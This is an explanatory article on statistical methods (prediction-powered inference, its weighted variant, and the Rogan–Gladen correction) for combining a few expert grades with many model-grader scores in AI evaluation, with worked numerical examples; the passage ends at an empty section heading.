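# Statistical methods for getting more from scarce expert grades in AI evaluation

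## Why expert grades are scarce, and how precise a small sample of them is

AI evaluation measures what an AI system can do. For some tasks, a computer can score the answers, for example by checking multiple-choice answers against a key or running tests on a program. Other tasks, such as proposing a cancer treatment or proving a new theorem, produce answers that only a person who knows the field can judge. That person's score for one answer is an expert grade. Because expert grades are slow and costly to collect, evaluators often also have a second AI model score the answers. This model is called a model grader (many papers call it an LLM judge, after "large language model", or an autorater). It can score thousands of answers cheaply, but it makes mistakes.

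Several statistical methods combine the two kinds of grade, using a few expert grades to correct for errors in a large number of model grades. The practical questions are how many expert grades a confident estimate of a capability still needs, and how much the model grader's mistakes reduce the number of expert grades saved.

### 722 manuscripts and too few readers

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or partial progress on, 372 open problems in mathematics. It withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 14 other manuscripts that had needed repairs by 10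 October, which they consider normal for frontier mathematics.

Producing the manuscripts was cheap. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. Checking the manuscripts is harder. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) described the correctness of an earlier batch of research-level proofs as "hard to establish without expert review".

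Software can do part of this work. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can verify a proof step by step. Around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language. Leech and colleagues put the figure at 42%, counting only complete proofs. When Lean accepts a proof, the theorem in the code is true, but someone still has to confirm that it matches the theorem in the paper.

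Checking that a Lean statement says what it is meant to say can be quick or very slow. Xena gives a two-line statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is trivially false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero. A mathematician who knows Lean would notice. The classification of the finite simple groups, which the company Axiom recently formalized, is much harder to check. A reader would have to go through about 5,600 lines of definitions to know that Axiom's statement is the right one, and Xena had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the part about the sporadic groups. In OpenAI's release, Xena found that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and sometimes covers only intermediate results. In mid-November, people had not yet done the outstanding checks, but Xena saw no reason to expect them to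 fail.

More than half of the papers had no Lean code, so a specialist has to read the argument. Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who found a favourite problem among those solved, tried to read the paper, and thought it so unintelligible that a journal editor should have rejected it (shared on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer, 2026).

The release also provides a measure of the model's ability. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, and the 372 results are about 9% of those, or about 6% counting only the 63% of results that OpenAI lists as fully solved. The value of these percentages depends on the share of the manuscripts that experts would accept. The three withdrawals are a poor guide to that share, because readers find errors in the papers they choose to read, and they tend to start, like Lee's colleague, with the problems they care about. Properly refereeing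 a few dozen randomly chosen manuscripts would give better evidence about the other seven hundred than a longer list of errors that people happened to find.

### What a grade costs

Prices are easier to find in medicine. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026), a paper on checking model graders against people, cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for labelling by an oncologist and notes that some tasks take several hours. At $500 an hour and one hour per answer, 100 expert grades cost $50,000. The cost is lower when answers are short or specialists are cheaper, but it recurs with each new AI model, because the new model writes new answers and grades of the last model's answers do not transfer to them.

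For mathematics, the available figures for expert checking are numbers of people and pages. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, nine mathematicians signed a 19-page companion paper to verify one OpenAI proof in May 2026. The article also gives OpenAI's stated computing cost for ten later results, published in August, as about $2,000, or $200 each. A day's work by one of the nine mathematicians would probably cost more than $200. The August results came with Lean proofs, so experts have to read only the statements, but treatment plans and legal opinions have no equivalent of Lean.

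An evaluator with thousands of answers will usually have expert grades for only a small part of them, and needs to know how precise an estimate those grades can give.

### The quantity to estimate, and the ways to miss it

Suppose an AI model has answered 2,000 questions, and experts would pass 1,400 of the answers and fail 600 if they had time to grade them all. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the average expert grade is 0.70, or 70%. This average is the quantity to estimate. The same reasoning applies to grades on a scale of 1 to 5. Two experts will sometimes disagree on an answer, but here the expert grade counts as the truth.

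The evaluator in this example can afford 100 expert grades. If the evaluator draws 100 of the 2,000 answers at random, each equally likely to be chosen, the share that the experts pass is an estimate of the 70%.

To judge how good the estimate is, we can imagine repeating the whole exercise many times, with a fresh random sample each time. The *bias* is the difference between the average of the estimates and the true value. It is zero for a random sample of expert grades, so the estimates have no tendency to be too high or too low. The *variance* measures how much the estimates scatter, as the average squared distance from their own average. Its square root is the *standard error*, which is easier to interpret because it is in the same units as the estimate and is roughly the size of a typical error.

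A *confidence interval* is a range around the estimate, usually about two standard errors to either side. Its *coverage* is the share of those imagined repetitions in which the range contains the true value. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage, but depending on the method and the data, its actual coverage can be 80% or even close to zero.

### What 100 expert grades are worth

For pass-or-fail grades the standard error has a simple formula. If a share p of all answers would pass, and experts grade n of them at random, then

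standard error = √( p × (1 − p) / n ).

With p = 0.7 and n = 100, the standard error is √(0.21 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so it is 70% plus or minus 9 points.

Fewer than one sample in ten will have exactly 70 passes. Suppose the experts pass 75 of their 100 answers. The evaluator, who does not know the true rate, puts 0.75 into the formula and reports 75% plus or minus 8.5 points, a range that includes the true 70%. Another evaluator might see 60 passes and report 60% plus or minus 9.6 points, a range that ends just below 70%. The range misses the true rate, on one side or the other, in about one sample in twenty, as expected with 95% coverage.

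Nine points is a lot. The range from 61% to 79% takes in a model that fails almost four answers in ten and a model that fails about two in ten, and for many decisions those are very different models. (Telling two models apart takes more grades still.)

Collecting more grades narrows the interval slowly, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of n. Halving it takes four times as many grades. With 400 expert grades the interval shrinks to plus or minus 4.5 points, and with 1,600 to about 2.2. At the oncologist's top rate of $500 for a one-hour grade, the first 9-point interval costs $50,000, the 4.5-point interval $200,000 and the 2.2-point interval $800,000. An interval of plus or minus 2 points would take slightly more than 2,000 grades, which is more than there are answers.

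That last margin of error is above zero, even though experts would have graded all 2,000 answers, because the formula treats the 2,000 questions as a sample from an endless supply of similar ones. For an evaluator who cares only about these 2,000 answers, 400 expert grades give a margin of plus or minus 4.0 points instead of 4.5. With 100 grades, the difference is too small to matter. Evaluators usually want to know how the model does on questions of this kind, and then the plain formula is the right one.

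Otherwise, the standard error depends on how many answers the experts grade and hardly at all on the size of the pool. One hundred random grades are about as informative about 200,000 answers as about 2,000.

### Letting the model grader do it alone

Model grades are cheap enough to collect for all 2,000 answers, but averaging them without any expert grades can give the wrong pass rate. Suppose the model grader passes 90% of the answers that experts would pass and 30% of those that experts would fail. Its grades would then be distributed as follows.

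| | Model grader passes | Model grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts would pass | 1,260 | 140 | 1,400 |
| Experts would fail | 180 | 420 | 600 |
| Total | 1,440 | 560 | 2,000 |

The model grader passes 1,440 of the 2,000 answers, so the average model grade is 72%. The true figure, the average expert grade, is 70%. The grader bias for this evaluated model is the average model grade minus the average expert grade, which is 2 percentage points.

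The grader gets 320 answers wrong, 16% of the total, but its average is only two points too high because most of the errors cancel out. It passes 180 bad answers, which raises the average, and fails 140 good ones, which lowers it, leaving a surplus of 40 passes.

More model grades do not help. If the model writes 20,000 or 200,000 answers and the model grader scores them all, the average settles closer to 72%. Averaging removes random errors, but some of a model grader's errors are systematic. Unell and colleagues mention known biases towards longer answers and towards a model's own output, and these remain however many answers are graded.

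The effect on the confidence interval is worse than the effect on the estimate. An evaluator who treated the 2,000 model grades as expert grades in the formula would get 72% plus or minus 2 points. Over many repetitions, intervals computed this way would contain the true 70% only about half the time. With 20,000 model grades, the interval would narrow to plus or minus 0.6 points and almost never contain the true value, because the extra grades reduce random error but not the model's bias.

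The model grader's estimate is off by 2 points, while the estimate from 100 expert grades has a standard error of 4.6, so in this example the biased estimate is usually closer. A common measure of an estimate's accuracy is its mean squared error, which is the square of the bias plus the variance. This is about 4 (in squared percentage points) for the model grader on the full set and 21 for 100 expert grades. The experts would have to grade about 525 answers to match the model grader's error. Unell and colleagues make a similar argument about estimating how closely a model grader's scores track human ones. They argue that when grades are very few, an unbiased estimate can vary so much that it is nearly useless, and a method that accepts some bias may come closer.

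A real evaluator would not know that the bias is 2 points. It is known here only because the example stipulates expert grades for all 2,000 answers. The bias is also small partly by luck. If the same model grader, with the same error rates, graded a weaker model whose answers experts would pass only 40% of the time, the average model grade would be 54%, which is 14 points too high. An estimate from 100 expert grades would be far more accurate. The evaluator cannot tell from the model grades alone whether the bias is small or large, and needs expert grades on some of the same answers to find out.

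An evaluator therefore still needs some expert grades, but can seldom afford enough of them to ignore the model grader. The evaluator can get more from the 100 expert grades by making better use of the model grades in the estimate and by choosing better which answers the experts grade.

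## Combining a model grader with a random sample of expert grades

The evaluator in the example has model grades for all 2,000 answers, averaging 72%, and expert grades for a random 100 of them. A simple way to use both is to measure the model grader's average error on those 100 answers and subtract it from the 72%. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gave this method its current name, PPI for short, though the idea is much older.

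### Correcting the average model grade

Write Y for the expert grade of an answer and F for its model grade, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Experts grade n random answers and leave N ungraded, so here n is 100 and N is 1,900. The PPI estimate is

estimate = (average of F over the N ungraded answers) + (average of Y − F over the n graded answers).

In the earlier illustration, the experts passed 75 of the 100 answers in one evaluator's sample. Suppose the model grader passed 78 of the same 100, which is 3 points higher than the experts' rate, and 1,362 of the other 1,900, or 71.7%. Subtracting the 3 points from 71.7% gives an estimate of 68.7%, which is closer to the true 70% than the experts' 75%.

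The estimate is also right on average. Over many random samples, F averages 72%, the model grader's true pass rate, and Y − F averages the expert pass rate minus the model grader's, which is 70 − 72 = −2 points. The sum is 70%, the expert pass rate. The model grader's pass rate is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, and the estimate is unbiased however bad the grader is. For the weaker model from earlier, the correction averages −14 points and brings the average model grade of 54% down to the true 40%. If a grader passes every answer, the average model grade is 100% and the correction is the experts' pass rate minus 100%, so the estimate equals the experts' pass rate and the grader does no harm.

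The variance of the estimate depends on how much the model grader's errors vary from answer to answer. The two averages come from separate answers, so their variances add:

variance of the estimate = Var(Y − F) / n + Var(F) / N,

where Var is the variance across single answers. In the example, Y − F is +1 for the 7% of answers that are good but fail with the model grader, −1 for the 9% that are bad but pass, and 0 for the remaining 84%. Its variance is 0.160, while the variance of the expert grades themselves is 0.21. Var(F) is 0.72 × 0.28, or 0.202, but dividing by 1,900 makes it almost negligible. The standard error is √(0.160/100 + 0.202/1,900), or 4.1 percentage points. Expert grades alone had 4.6.

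The 2,000 model grades improve precision only modestly. Without the model grader, the same precision would require about 123 expert grades.

### Why the plain version can lose, and the weight that repairs it

With a less accurate grader, plain PPI can be worse than ignoring the model grades. Suppose the grader passes 80% of the good answers and 40% of the bad ones. It still agrees with the experts on 74% of answers, but the standard error of plain PPI is now 5.2 points, which is larger than the standard error from the 100 expert grades alone.

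This happens because subtracting F from Y removes the variation that the two grades share and adds the variation that belongs to F alone. The shared variation is measured by the covariance, Cov(Y, F), which is the average product of the two grades' deviations from their own averages. When experts grade only a small fraction of the answers, the condition for plain PPI to beat expert grades alone is that Var(F) is less than 2 × Cov(Y, F) (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026, *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*). The original grader meets this condition, since 0.202 is less than 0.252, but the less accurate one does not, since 0.218 is more than 0.168.

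Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, repaired this by giving the model grades a weight, λ (lambda):

estimate = (average of Y over the graded answers) + λ × (average of F over the ungraded answers − average of F over the graded answers).

The estimate is plain PPI when λ is 1 and uses only the expert grades when λ is 0. It is unbiased for any fixed λ. The two averages in the last bracket estimate the same pass rate, so their difference averages zero over repeated random samples.

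Writing the estimate this way also makes it easier to see why the method works. The experts passed 75 of their 100 answers, but the model grades suggest that those 100 happened to be better than the rest, since the grader passed 78% of them and only 71.7% of the others. The estimate should therefore be lower than 75%, and λ sets how much lower.

Plain PPI subtracts the full gap of 6.3 points, which is too much. Experts would pass 1,260 (87.5%) of the 1,440 answers that the model grader passes, and 140 (25%) of the 560 that it fails. Because the model grader is sometimes wrong, replacing an answer it fails with one it passes adds only 0.625 expert passes to the sample on average. The best λ should therefore be near 0.625.

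To find it exactly, write the variance of the estimate as a function of λ:

variance of the estimate = [ Var(Y) − 2λ × Cov(Y, F) + λ² × (1 + n/N) × Var(F) ] / n.

This is a parabola in λ, and its lowest point is at

best λ = Cov(Y, F) / [ (1 + n/N) × Var(F) ].

In the example, the covariance is 0.63 − 0.70 × 0.72 = 0.126, where 0.63 is the share of answers that both graders pass. Dividing by Var(F) gives the earlier value of 0.625. Dividing again by 1 + n/N reduces it to 0.59, because the average over the 1,900 ungraded answers is itself a slightly noisy estimate.

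Putting the best λ back into the variance gives

variance of the estimate = Var(Y) / n × [ 1 − ρ² × N / (N + n) ].

Here ρ² is the squared correlation, Cov(Y, F)² / (Var(Y) × Var(F)). It is the share of the variation in expert grades that the model grades can predict linearly, and in the example it is 0.375. The variance is then 0.0021 × (1 − 0.375 × 0.95), or 0.00135, and the standard error is 3.7 points. The 95% interval shrinks from plus or minus 9 points to about 7.2. Without the model grader, the evaluator would need about 155 expert grades for the same precision, so the savings factor is 1.55. At the oncologist's top rate, the other 55 grades would have cost $27,500. (Unlimited model grades would only raise the 155 to 160.)

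The table compares four model graders in the same setting, where 100 expert grades alone have a standard error of 4.6 points.

| Model grader | Plain PPI, standard error | Best λ | PPI with best λ, standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 90% of good answers, 30% of bad | 4.1 | 0.59 | 3.7 |
| Passes 80% of good answers, 40% of bad | 5.2 | 0.37 | 4.2 |
| Tosses a coin | 6.9 | 0 | 4.6 |
| Is always wrong | 9.2 | −0.95 | 1.0 |

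The coin-tossing grader gets a weight of zero and does no damage. The grader that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, and a negative λ turns its grades around. (An evaluator who found a strongly negative λ in practice should first check whether someone had swapped the codes for pass and fail.)

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic compared the versions in a simulation. They drew true values from a normal distribution with variance 1 and made predictions by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, 1 or 2. With the smallest noise, the weighted version behaved like plain PPI, and with the largest it behaved much like the labelled data alone. With the middle level, it clearly beat both. At that level, the prediction errors vary exactly as much as the true values, so plain PPI gains nothing over the labelled data alone. By the formulas, the best λ is then about one half,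 which cuts the variance of the estimate almost in half.

In practice, the evaluator doesn't know the covariance and has to estimate λ from the graded answers. Suppose that in the sample above, the experts also passed 69 of the 78 answers that the model grader passed. The estimated λ is then 0.50, and the evaluator reports 71.8% plus or minus 7 points. Estimating λ from the same grades adds a small bias, and with very few grades it can make the interval too narrow.

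### Comparing two models

Often the evaluator wants to know which of two models is better, and by how much. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) extends PPI to this question. Both models answer the same questions, and experts grade both answers to a random sample of those questions. For each question, the difference between the two expert grades replaces Y, and the difference between the two model grades replaces F. The formulas for the estimate and the best λ stay the same. When there are many more ungraded questions than graded ones, the fraction of expert grades saved is about equal to the squared correlation between the differences in expert grades and the differences in model grades.

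Suppose model A passes on 70% of questions and model B on 60%. Both pass on 50%, only A on 20%, only B on 10%, and neither on 20%. The model grader has the same error rates as in the running example for both models, and its mistakes on the two answers to a question are independent. Experts give 200 grades, 100 for each model, and each model has another 1,900 ungraded answers. The standard errors of the estimated gap, in percentage points, are as follows.

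| | Expert grades alone | PPI with best λ |
|---|---|---|
| Each model graded on different questions | 6.7 | 5.4 |
| Both models graded on the same questions | 5.4 | 4.6 |

The true gap between the models is 10 points. On the same questions, PPI gives an interval of plus or minus 9 points, just narrow enough to separate the models in a typical sample. Expert grades alone give an interval of plus or minus 10.6 points.

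In this example, giving both models the same questions helps about as much as adding the model grader. The two gains overlap a little, so PPI cuts the variance by 36% when the models answer different questions but by only 27% when they answer the same ones. Subtracting one model's grade from the other's cancels much of the effect of what the two answers share, such as a hard question, but not the grader's independent mistakes.

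Gao and colleagues tested the method on six sets of machine translations from an annual competition, in which people had already scored every translation. They repeatedly drew 20 to 200 inputs with their human scores and 800 with the human scores hidden. When they relied on an AI grader alone, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true difference between the two systems only about 30% of the time. The PPI intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human scores alone. Grading the two systems on different inputs raised the variance of the PPI estimate by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset, so the advice to use the same questions seems sound beyond the toy example.

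An evaluator can badly misestimate the gap between two models by pooling their expert grades, computing a single correction, and applying it to each model's average. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the shared correction cancels when the evaluator subtracts one estimate from the other, which leaves the uncorrected gap between the model grader's averages. For the models that experts would pass 70% and 40% of the time, those averages are 72% and 54%, so the evaluator would report a gap of about 18 points instead of 30. More expert grades would not fix this. The evaluator can instead compute a separate correction for each model, or work with the differences between the models on each question, as Gao and colleagues do.

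### Where the method comes from

Several fields arrived at this estimator separately, and each has a useful way of looking at it.

In computer simulation, this method is called control variates. An analyst wants to estimate the average of one quantity from a limited number of random draws and knows the exact average of a related quantity. The analyst compares the related quantity's average in the draws with its known average and uses the difference to adjust the estimate. The best adjustment multiplies this difference by the slope from a regression of the first quantity on the related one. In AI evaluation, the model grades are the related quantity, and their average is known almost exactly from a large pool of answers.

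Survey statisticians had the same formula by 1976, when Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published it as the difference estimator. A statistical office that has records on everybody but survey answers from only a few people predicts everybody's answer, averages the predictions, and adds the average prediction error found in the sample. Mozer shows that this is algebraically identical to plain PPI, and that the weighted version corresponds to another survey method, the generalized regression estimator. The main difference is the target of the estimate. Survey statisticians would usually treat the example's 2,000 answers as the whole population, which lowers the standard error of plain PPI from 4.1 to 3.9 points.

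Mozer complains that the PPI literature does not fully acknowledge this ancestry. That seems a little harsh on the original paper, in which Angelopoulos and colleagues say outright that their estimator of an average is the difference estimator. The complaint better fits their follow-up, *PPI++*, which mentions survey methods only briefly and says that they do not use machine learning. But *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) lists survey estimators built on regression trees from 2019 and on random forests from 2023. The connection is useful to evaluators because survey statisticians have spent decades working out how to choose samples and check for problems.

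A third view, from research on missing data, treats the expert grades of the 1,900 ungraded answers as missing values. An analyst can fill in each missing value with a prediction, which works if the predictions are right on average. Or the analyst can use only the observed values and weight each by one over its chance of being observed, which works if those chances are right. A *doubly robust* estimator combines the two methods and gives the right answer in large samples if either condition holds. Kang and Schafer (2008), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, trace these estimators to 1994 work by Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao, and note that survey statisticians' regression estimators were already doubly robust.

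In the running example, the doubly robust calculation goes like this. Each answer has a 1 in 20 chance of getting an expert grade. Start with the model grade for all 2,000 answers. For each of the 100 graded answers, add 20 times the difference Y − F, because that answer stands for 20. Then average over the 2,000. The result is plain PPI, except that the model grades now come from all the answers and not only from the ungraded ones. (In the λ formula this is a weight of 0.95, and the standard error is 4.0 points instead of 4.1.)

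*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) explains why evaluators are in a better position than most people who work with missing data. In a medical study, patients drop out for reasons the researchers can only guess at. An evaluator decides which answers the experts see, and so knows exactly how likely each answer was to be graded. That part of the method is therefore correct by design, and the method works even if the other part, the model grader, is badly wrong.

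Kim also splits the variance into the variance the evaluator would have if experts had graded every answer and a penalty for the missing grades. In the running example with the best λ, the penalty makes up 92% of the variance. The evaluator has plenty of answers, and precision is limited mainly by how poorly the model grades predict the missing expert grades.

In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) brought control variates to the evaluation of language systems. They collected about 10,000 judgments from online workers on machine-written summaries and answers to questions. For their automatic graders, they used the metrics of the time, most of which count the words that a system's output shares with a reference text. The method worked as expected from theory, but reduced the number of human judgments needed by only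 7% to 13%.

The metrics were the weak point. On the question-answering task, 56% of the distinct responses were correct but scored below 0.5 out of 1 on a standard word-overlap metric. A better formula would not have made up for this. Chaganty and colleagues proved that no unbiased estimator using the same metric and the same human judgments can have a lower worst-case variance than theirs, given how strongly the two correlate and how noisy the judgments are.

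The human judgments were a weak point too. When the people who grade disagree with each other, a single grade is a noisy reading of what their average would be, and a model grader cannot remove that noise. If γ (gamma) is the variance from this disagreement divided by the true variance between answers, then with a large pool of answers

savings factor = (1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ),

where ρ is now the correlation between the model grade and the average human judgment. With γ at zero and the running example's ρ² of 0.375, the factor is 1.6. For ratings of overall summary quality, Chaganty and colleagues measured a γ of 1, which would bring it down to 1.23, and even a perfect metric could not do better than 2. Asking workers to correct the summaries instead of rating them lowered γ to 0.36. That changes what the evaluator is measuring, though, since the amount of editing a summary needs is not quite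 the same thing as its quality.

By 2023 machine-learning predictions had become much better. Angelopoulos and colleagues also extended the correction from averages to medians, regression coefficients and many other quantities, for predictions from any system. A pass rate is an average, so an evaluator who wants one doesn't need this generality and could use the 1976 formula.

### What the evaluator has to get right

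PPI works with any model grader, but the experts must grade a random sample of the answers. Suppose half of the answers are long, and the model grader is 10 points too generous on long answers and 6 points too harsh on short ones, so it is still 2 points too generous on average. If busy experts grade only short answers, the evaluator will conclude that the grader is 6 points too harsh, add 6 points to its 72%, and report about 78%. Grading more short answers would make the evaluator more confident in this estimate without correcting the error.

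The evaluator can deliberately send the experts more answers of some kinds, as long as the evaluator knows each answer's chance of selection and weights the graded answers accordingly. Plain PPI assumes equal chances, so it loses the doubly robust guarantee when selection depends on the answers, as Song and colleagues point out. If the experts picked the answers themselves, the evaluator has to guess the chances, as the medical researchers did. Kang and Schafer simulated a case in which both the predictions and the guessed chances were somewhat wrong. None of the doubly robust methods they tried did better than simply filling in the predictions.

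The graded and ungraded answers must also come from the same population, meaning the same evaluated model and the same mix of questions. Expert grades of last year's model can't be used, because the grader's error can change with the evaluated model. The grader must stay the same too. Mozer notes that companies often update their language models without notice, so the version that scores the ungraded answers may differ from the one the experts checked. Scoring all 2,000 answers in one go, with a fixed version and prompt, avoids this problem.

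Finally, the evaluator must not fit the model grader to the same expert grades that later measure its error. An evaluator can easily make this mistake by rewriting the model grader's instructions until it disagrees less with the 100 expert grades. In the extreme case, the grader memorizes the 100 grades. Its measured error is then zero, so plain PPI makes no correction, and the evaluator reports the grader's raw average on the other 1,900 answers with an interval of plus or minus 2 points. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping. In their tests on housing prices, it produced intervals that were too narrow and contained the true value less often than they should.

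The simplest remedy is to set some expert grades aside for improving the grader and never use them for the correction. With only 100 grades, it is hard to spare any. Cross-fitting is an alternative that splits the grades into, say, five groups of 20. The evaluator fits the grader on four groups, measures its error on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been held out once. Every expert grade is then used for both fitting and correction, but each version of the grader is tested only on answers that were not used to fit it. This is straightforward when a computer does the fitting. It is harder when a person rewrites the prompt, because that person would have to forget the 20 held-out answers each time.

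## Correcting with the model grader's error rates, and reusing them for the next model

PPI needs new expert grades for every new model because its correction depends on the model. In the earlier examples, the correction averaged −2 points for the 70% model and −14 for the 40% model. But the model grader passed 90% of the good answers and 30% of the bad ones for both models. An evaluator who corrects with those two rates, instead of the average error, could in principle use the same correction for both.

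### From the observed pass rate back to the true one

Suppose the true pass rate is θ (theta). The grader passes 90% of the good answers and 30% of the rest, so it passes 0.90 × θ + 0.30 × (1 − θ) of all answers. Solving for θ gives

true pass rate = (observed pass rate − b) / (a − b),

where a is the share of good answers that the grader passes and b is the share of bad ones. In the running example the observed rate is 0.72, so the true rate is (0.72 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. For the weaker model it is 0.24 / 0.60 = 0.40. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in an epidemiology journal in 1978, to work out how common a disease is from a screening test that makes mistakes in both directions.

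Statisticians call the difference a − b Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses by coin toss. Dividing by J magnifies any error in the formula's numerator. With the running example's J of 0.6, a 1-point error in the numerator becomes 1.7 points in the estimate, and with a J of 0.2 it becomes 5 points. When J is 0, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate. The grader then passes good and bad answers equally often, so its pass rate doesn't depend on the true one.

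If the evaluator knew a and b exactly, 2,000 model grades would give a standard error of 1.7 points with no expert grades. Experts working alone would have to grade 750 answers to match that. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate a and b from expert grades. If experts grade 100 random answers, about 30 will be bad, so the estimate of b has a standard error of 8 points.

### What it costs to measure the error rates

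Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that includes this uncertainty. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, it rests on

variance = [ p(1 − p)/N + θ² × a(1 − a)/n₁ + (1 − θ)² × b(1 − b)/n₀ ] / J²,

where p is the grader's pass rate on N answers without expert grades, and a and b come from n₁ good and n₀ bad answers that experts have graded. The first term shrinks as model grades accumulate. The other two shrink only with more expert grades. The table applies the formula to four graders, again with 100 random expert grades and 1,900 other answers. Standard errors are in percentage points, and expert grades alone have 4.6.

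| Grader passes | J | Rates known exactly | Rates measured on the 100 | PPI with best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of good answers, 10% of bad | 0.85 | 1.2 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| 90% of good, 30% of bad | 0.6 | 1.7 | 6.2 | 3.7 |
| 80% of good, 40% of bad | 0.4 | 2.6 | 11.1 | 4.2 |
| 60% of good, 40% of bad | 0.2 | 5.6 | 25 | 4.5 |

With the running example's grader, the evaluator would get a better estimate by ignoring the model grades than by correcting them this way. For the evaluator whose experts passed 75 of their 100 answers, the grader passed 69 of those 75 (92%) and 9 of the other 25 (36%). It passed 71.7% of the answers the experts didn't grade. The corrected estimate is (0.717 − 0.36) / (0.92 − 0.36), or 64%, plus or minus about 14 points. Weighted PPI gave 71.8%, plus or minus 7 points, from the same grades.

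An identity in Fiedler (2026), *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, helps to explain the difference. Rogan–Gladen is the weighted PPI estimate with λ set to 1/J. In the running example that is 1.67, when the best value is 0.59, so the estimate overreacts to the chance make-up of the expert sample. With unlimited model grades, its variance is

variance = Var(Y) / n × (1 − ρ²) / ρ².

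Weighted PPI has the same variance as Rogan–Gladen, but without the division by ρ². Rogan–Gladen therefore has lower variance than expert grades alone only if ρ² is above one half, and the grader in the running example has a ρ² of 0.375.

Lee and colleagues derive an equivalent condition on the error rates. A grader that is equally accurate on good and bad answers must be right at least 85% of the time to help when the true pass rate is 50%, and about 93% of the time when the pass rate is 90%. They checked seven recent models against users' votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two anonymous answers. None met the condition, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1-mini met it.

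Lee and colleagues tested their corrected intervals by simulating the same 90%/30% grader with 1,000 answers, 200 expert grades and true pass rates from 0 to 100%. Over 10,000 repetitions, the 95% intervals contained the true pass rate close to 95% of the time, whatever that rate was. Intervals from the raw model grades almost never contained it, except at a few pass rates.

Their planning figure of about 200 expert grades for an interval less than 10 points wide assumes an observed pass rate of 30%. With this grader, that implies a true pass rate of zero, where half the interval would be negative and is cut off. At the running example's 72%, an interval 10 points wide requires about 540 expert grades, compared with 320 for experts alone and 200 for weighted PPI.

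Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They proved that in large samples even plain PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the grader is perfect, and that for pass-or-fail grades no well-behaved estimator can improve on PPI with the best λ. They also simulated 2,000 answers with 20, 100 or 200 human labels, and graders that were right 60% to 80% of the time. When the grader was right 60% of the time on both good and bad answers, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those of weighted PPI.

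Their test on real data used Chatbot Arena votes on Claude Opus 4 against three other models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. They kept 10% of the votes as labels and hid the rest. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide for weighted PPI, 35 to 44 for plain PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen, which is too wide to be useful. Even the weighted PPI intervals were wider than the 23 to 26 points or so that the plain formula would have given from the 41 to 49 labels alone. The graders had a J between 0.14 and 0.46, and with so few labels they seem to have added nothing.

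### Measuring once and grading every later model

The evaluator therefore has little reason to prefer Rogan–Gladen for a single model. Its appeal is that the evaluator could measure a and b once and apply them to later models without new expert grades.

Suppose experts grade 1,000 random answers from the first model. When the weaker model arrives, the evaluator runs the model grader on 2,000 of its answers, observes 54%, and converts this to 40% with a standard error of 3.3 points. Getting that precision from experts alone would take about 220 new grades. By the fifth such model, the original 1,000 grades have paid for themselves. (Any error in the measured rates also carries over to all five, so it does not average out.)

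A PPI correction can't be reused this way. An evaluator who applied the first model's correction of −2 points to the weaker model would report a pass rate of 52% instead of 40%. Lee and colleagues show the same problem in a simulation where they held the evaluated model's pass rate at 50% and varied the expert-graded set's pass rate from 25% to 75%. The PPI estimate was biased whenever the two rates differed, but the Rogan–Gladen estimate was not.

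That simulation keeps the grader's error rates fixed, and reusing them for another model depends on that assumption. The grader can pass good answers at one rate and bad answers at another, but neither rate can depend on which model wrote the answers. This is doubtful because a stronger model will probably make subtler mistakes, which are harder to catch, and a model may write in a style that makes the grader more likely to pass its answers.

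Experts might also pass 70% of a new model's answers, but its bad answers might be more persuasive, so that the grader passes 50% of them instead of 30%. The observed pass rate would then be 0.63 + 0.15 = 78%. Correcting with the old rates gives (0.78 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 80%, which is further from the true 70%. With error rates from the 1,000 old grades, the evaluator would report 80% plus or minus 5 points, and the model grades alone would not reveal the error.

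Fiedler gives the general formula for this bias:

bias = [ θ × (change in a) + (1 − θ) × (change in b) ] / J,

where J is the old value. In the example it is 0.3 × 0.2 / 0.6, or 10 points. A weak grader is therefore risky to reuse even when its error rates shift only slightly.

### What happened with two real models

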